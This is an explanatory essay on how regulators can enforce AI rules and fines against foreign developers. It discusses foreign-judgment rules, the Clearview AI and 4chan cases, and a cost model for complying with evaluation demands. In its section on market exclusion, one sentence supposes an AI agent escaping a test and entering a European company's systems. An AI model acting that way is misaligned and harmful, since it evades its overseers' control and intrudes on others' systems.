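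Under the revenue rule, courts generally refuse to enforce another country's taxes. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords refused to let India collect tax from a company in liquidation in England. If a government charged developers a levy to pay for evaluations, the rule could prevent it from collecting the levy through the courts of a foreign developer's home country.

Judges defend both rules by arguing that collecting such debts would extend a foreign government's power into their own country and require courts to decide which foreign policies deserve help. But the rules also mean that a company can profit from foreign customers while ignoring the laws that protect them. Governments can agree on exceptions. For example, the United States has tax treaties with Canada and France that provide for each country to help collect the other's taxes, but no similar treaty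 appears to cover AI fines.

A regulator can't avoid the penal rule by first getting a judgment from its own courts, because an American judge will look at what the judgment is for. Most American states, including California, have a statute on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and taxes. The statute still lets judges enforce a fine out of comity, but they have little reason to. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 applies in Britain and the EU but excludes revenue and administrative matters, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

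Private claims are easier to enforce abroad. A London evaluator that won $150,000 in damages in an English court could normally have the judgment recognised in California. If the evaluator wanted access to a model, an arbitral award would be more useful, because California's recognition statute covers only money judgments, while the New York Convention also covers awards that order a party to do something.

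A court can even enforce a foreign penalty if a private person receives the money. A French court ordered a San Francisco art publisher to pay €2 million for selling photographs of Picasso's works in breach of an earlier order. In *De Fontbrune v Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the payment was not a penalty under the California statute, because it compensated the copyright owner. An evaluator with a similar order from a Paris court might be able to collect on it, even though the French state could not collect a fine for the same conduct.

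A party that wins a judgment still has to find assets to seize. In November 2025 an American court recognised an arbitral award against Spain and entered judgment for more than $47 million. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Blasket Renewable Investments LLC v Kingdom of Spain* (2026), the creditor then subpoenaed American companies that supplied Spain's football team at the World Cup, seeking information about Spain's assets.

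### What a regulator can reach at home

A regulator doesn't need a foreign court to enforce a decision inside its own territory, and a developer that sells there usually has several things there that the regulator can act against.

| Local target | What the regulator can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | Seize the parent's shares in it and any money it owes the parent | The subsidiary is a separate company and doesn't automatically owe the parent's fine |
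| Property | Seize bank balances, offices and servers | The developer can move money out before the decision |
| Customers | Get a court to redirect payments they owe the developer | Works only while they keep buying |
| Cloud contracts | Press cloud companies to stop offering the model | Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission power over developers, not over cloud companies |
| Market access | Order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model | The developer may not be selling there |

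Britain's Online Safety Act goes further than the AI Act on intermediaries. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a website, or internet providers to block it. The company must still be breaking its other duties under the Act, because an unpaid fine alone is not enough, as Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains.

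A regulator can collect a fine from a foreign developer that has property in its jurisdiction, but not quickly. Ireland's data-protection regulator, which supervises many of the largest American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. The European Commission's fines are easier to collect because the EU treaties make them directly enforceable in member states. A national authority checks only that the Commission's decision is authentic, and only the EU courts can suspend collection.

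### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from public websites and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It has collected more than 60 billion images. European privacy regulators have repeatedly found this unlawful.

| Country | Date | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | Apparently unpaid |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
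| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Apparently unpaid |
| France | October 2022, increased in May 2023 | €25.2 million | Apparently unpaid |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Apparently unpaid |

Clearview's four EU fines come to €95.7 million. The evidence that it hasn't paid them is a statement by noyb, the privacy group led by Max Schrems, in TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. Clearview has no office in the EU and never appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*. The AI Act also relies on a representative to receive demands, but a developer willing to ignore the rest of the Act could also ignore the duty to appoint one.

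Clearview contested the case in Britain, arguing that data-protection law did not apply because its customers were foreign police forces. The First-tier Tribunal agreed in October 2023 that the company's work fell outside the law's subject matter, though not its territorial reach, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* sets out. On 6 October 2025, the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision and held that the Information Commissioner had jurisdiction.

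The ruling left the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine itself was justified. Clearview got permission to appeal that December (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026) and has apparently not yet ruled. More than four years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing over whether the regulator could impose it. Clearview told the court that its tool doesn't monitor people's behaviour and that the Commissioner's order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

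The case suggests that a regulator can win on jurisdiction against an AI developer with no local presence and still not get paid. The same ruling would worry a developer with large British revenue much more, because it would lose the argument that the law didn't apply to it, and bailiffs acting for Ofcom or the Information Commissioner could then seize its local assets.

Private plaintiffs got more from Clearview in the United States, its home country, where a judge approved a class-action settlement in March 2025 that promised them a 23% stake in the company. In October 2025, noyb tried to put pressure on the people who run Clearview by filing a criminal complaint in Austria, where some GDPR violations can lead to prison. A conviction would mainly deter executives who travel to Europe. The AI Act has no comparable criminal penalties for the staff of model developers.

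### 4chan and Ofcom

The dispute between Ofcom and 4chan, an American internet forum, began with a request for information, as many disputes over AI evaluations do. Ofcom twice offered 4chan an introductory meeting in spring 2025 and got no reply, according to the law firm Katten. It then demanded information under the Online Safety Act. On 16 June, Ofcom emailed its *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information* (2025), copying the forum's addresses for advertisers and journalists.

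4chan didn't answer. On 13 October 2025 Ofcom fined it £20,000 for ignoring two requests, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply from March, confirms that the daily penalty reached its cap:

total for not answering = £20,000 + (60 × £100) = £26,000

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000 for other breaches, including £450,000 for failing to check the ages of users who could see pornography. Ofcom warned in *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* of further daily penalties of up to £800 in total if the company hadn't complied by 2 April. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied to a payment demand with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. He told LBC that American lawyers joke that improperly served papers have as much legal effect as hamster bedding.

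4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that the Act was unenforceable against them. They claimed that Ofcom had violated their constitutional rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches and compelled self-incrimination. They also complained that Ofcom had bypassed the legal assistance treaty between Britain and the United States when it sent them documents, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

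Ofcom replied that it was a foreign state body with immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, so the court couldn't hear the case (MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025)). On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction. He said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*).

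The judge also discussed what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect in the United States. He wrote, in passages quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and aren't necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments at all. Byrne somewhat overstates these remarks by treating them as conclusive, because they weren't needed to decide the case and, as he says, neither side had argued the point about penalties. But they follow settled law, and Ofcom would take a considerable risk by testing them.

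Ofcom has had little more success in its other cases. Between April 2025 and June 2026, it imposed £6.1 million in penalties on nine companies based abroad or of unstated location. In October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of eleven fines, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Dawes accepted that Ofcom would eventually have to give up on some of the money if foreign courts obstructed collection.

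Enforcement can succeed even when a fine goes unpaid. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, including £30,000 for not answering an information request, and the provider introduced age checks. The provider may have wanted to keep its British audience or avoid a court order blocking its site.

An AI developer with no British or European presence could follow 4chan's example and probably avoid paying a fine. Its constitutional argument would be weaker, because asking a developer how it secures its model interferes less with free speech than regulating what users can post, but it could still rely on the penal rule. It probably couldn't get an American court to stop the European Commission in advance. In 2014 a federal appeals court treated the European Community as an agency of foreign states, so the Commission could make much the same immunity argument as Ofcom.

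Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove immunity from what their supporters call foreign censors. The final wording would determine whether a demand to test a model counted as censorship.

Developers with large local revenue can hardly dismiss a regulator's demands. Meta, X and TikTok also objected to Ofcom's demands for data, but they challenged the burden in court and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

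### Whether it pays to comply

A developer that cares only about money should give access if

cost of access < (p × F) + (q × R)

Here p is the probability that the regulator both imposes and collects a fine, and F is the amount of the fine. q is the probability that the regulator excludes the developer's products, and R is the local revenue the developer would then lose, minus the costs it would save.

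These numbers are invented. The large developer has worldwide turnover of €30 billion, so its maximum fine under the AI Act is €900 million, but it expects a fine of €300 million. The small developer has customers in the EU but no property there. The third developer releases its model weights for anyone to download and sells nothing in the EU.

| | Large developer | Small developer | Open-weights developer |
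|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of access | €20 million | €500,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected fine (F) | €300 million | €2 million | €5 million |
| Probability of paying it (p) | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Revenue lost by exclusion (R) | €2 billion | €1.5 million | €0 |
| Probability of exclusion (q) | 5% | 10% | Irrelevant |
| Expected cost of refusing | €250 million | €190,000 | €50,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |

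The large developer should comply by a wide margin, unless access makes it more likely that somebody steals its weights. Suppose a theft would cost it €50 billion. Access would then stop being worthwhile if it raised the chance of theft by more than

(€250 million − €20 million) ÷ €50 billion = 0.46%

This is less than one chance in 200. A regulator that wants a large developer to cooperate may therefore achieve more by improving its own security, or by testing on the developer's hardware, than by threatening a larger fine.

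A higher fine would do little to persuade the small developer either, because it expects not to pay. The regulator could change the developer's decision by making access cheaper. If remote tests cost the developer €100,000 in staff time instead of €500,000, it would probably comply to protect its European sales.

The open-weights developer has almost no financial reason to answer, though a foreign evaluator that can download the model also needs less from it.

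The probabilities are guesses, and the Commission has no record of AI Act fines from which to estimate them. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long a fine might take. Christoph notes that none of the early proceedings against large platforms led to a fine in the first year. X was among the first companies investigated, and the Commission fined it €120 million only in December 2025, about two years after opening the case. A developer that expects to retire its model within months may care little about a fine that far away.

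The calculation also leaves out reputation and precedent. A bank might stop buying from a developer that refused a safety test, whereas some of 4chan's users probably admire the site's defiance. A developer that opens its model to one government can also expect others to ask for access.

A home-state order like the American one of June 2026 can override the comparison. The American government can also change p and q by threatening retaliation, such as Section 301 tariffs. If the Commission fears for European exports, a large developer's chance of paying may be much lower than 50%. A small developer can't count on that protection, because the American government is less likely to start a trade dispute over a small company.

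### When exclusion defeats its purpose

Excluding a developer from a market may be a regulator's strongest threat because of the revenue at stake, especially if the developer has little property to seize. But exclusion serves some laws better than others. When a pornography site blocks British users, Ofcom has largely achieved the law's purpose, because British children can no longer easily see the site. European evaluators, however, still don't know what a model can do after its developer withdraws it from Europe.

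Keeping a model off the European market may not protect Europeans from it. A criminal in a country where the model is sold can use it to attack a hospital in Munich, and an agent that escapes from a test in California can enter a European company's systems. Meanwhile, European companies can't use the model to find flaws in their own software.

Exclusion from the market can also weaken the regulator's legal authority over the developer. Once a developer had withdrawn a model from the EU market, the Commission would find it harder to demand tests of the next version.

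Users can also get around geographic blocks. An online suicide forum responded to Ofcom's enforcement by blocking British internet addresses, but its landing page for British users promoted ways around the block until Ofcom intervened. People can reach a chatbot withdrawn from their country through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Withdrawing an open-weight model would be even less effective, because copies already on European computers would keep working.

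Defenders of exclusion reply that regulators threaten it so that they won't have to use it. If a developer leaves the market, they argue, the threat failed in that case, but regulators should still make it in others. Their best evidence is the American trading ban, which got inspectors into China although no company was removed from an American exchange under the 2020 Act.

The arithmetic partly supports them. In the example above, exclusion would cost the large developer €2 billion, which it could avoid by spending €20 million on access. Even if it were sure never to pay a fine, it should comply whenever it thought the chance of exclusion was above 1%, so the Commission's threat to exclude it wouldn't have to be very credible.

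But a developer that doubts the threat can refuse to comply. The Commission must then either exclude a model that European companies depend on or show every other developer that it was bluffing. It would have a better option if it could start with a smaller restriction, such as stopping new sales to consumers while existing business customers and security teams kept their access, and add others on dates announced in advance. Each step would harm Europeans less than a complete ban, so the developer would have more reason to believe the Commission would take it.

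Staged exclusion still works only if the developer wants to sell in Europe. It would give the Commission no leverage over the open-weights developer in the table, or over a company that sells its most dangerous model only at home. For those models, European evaluators would have to rely on downloaded copies, tests by the developer's own government, or whatever the developer chose to share.
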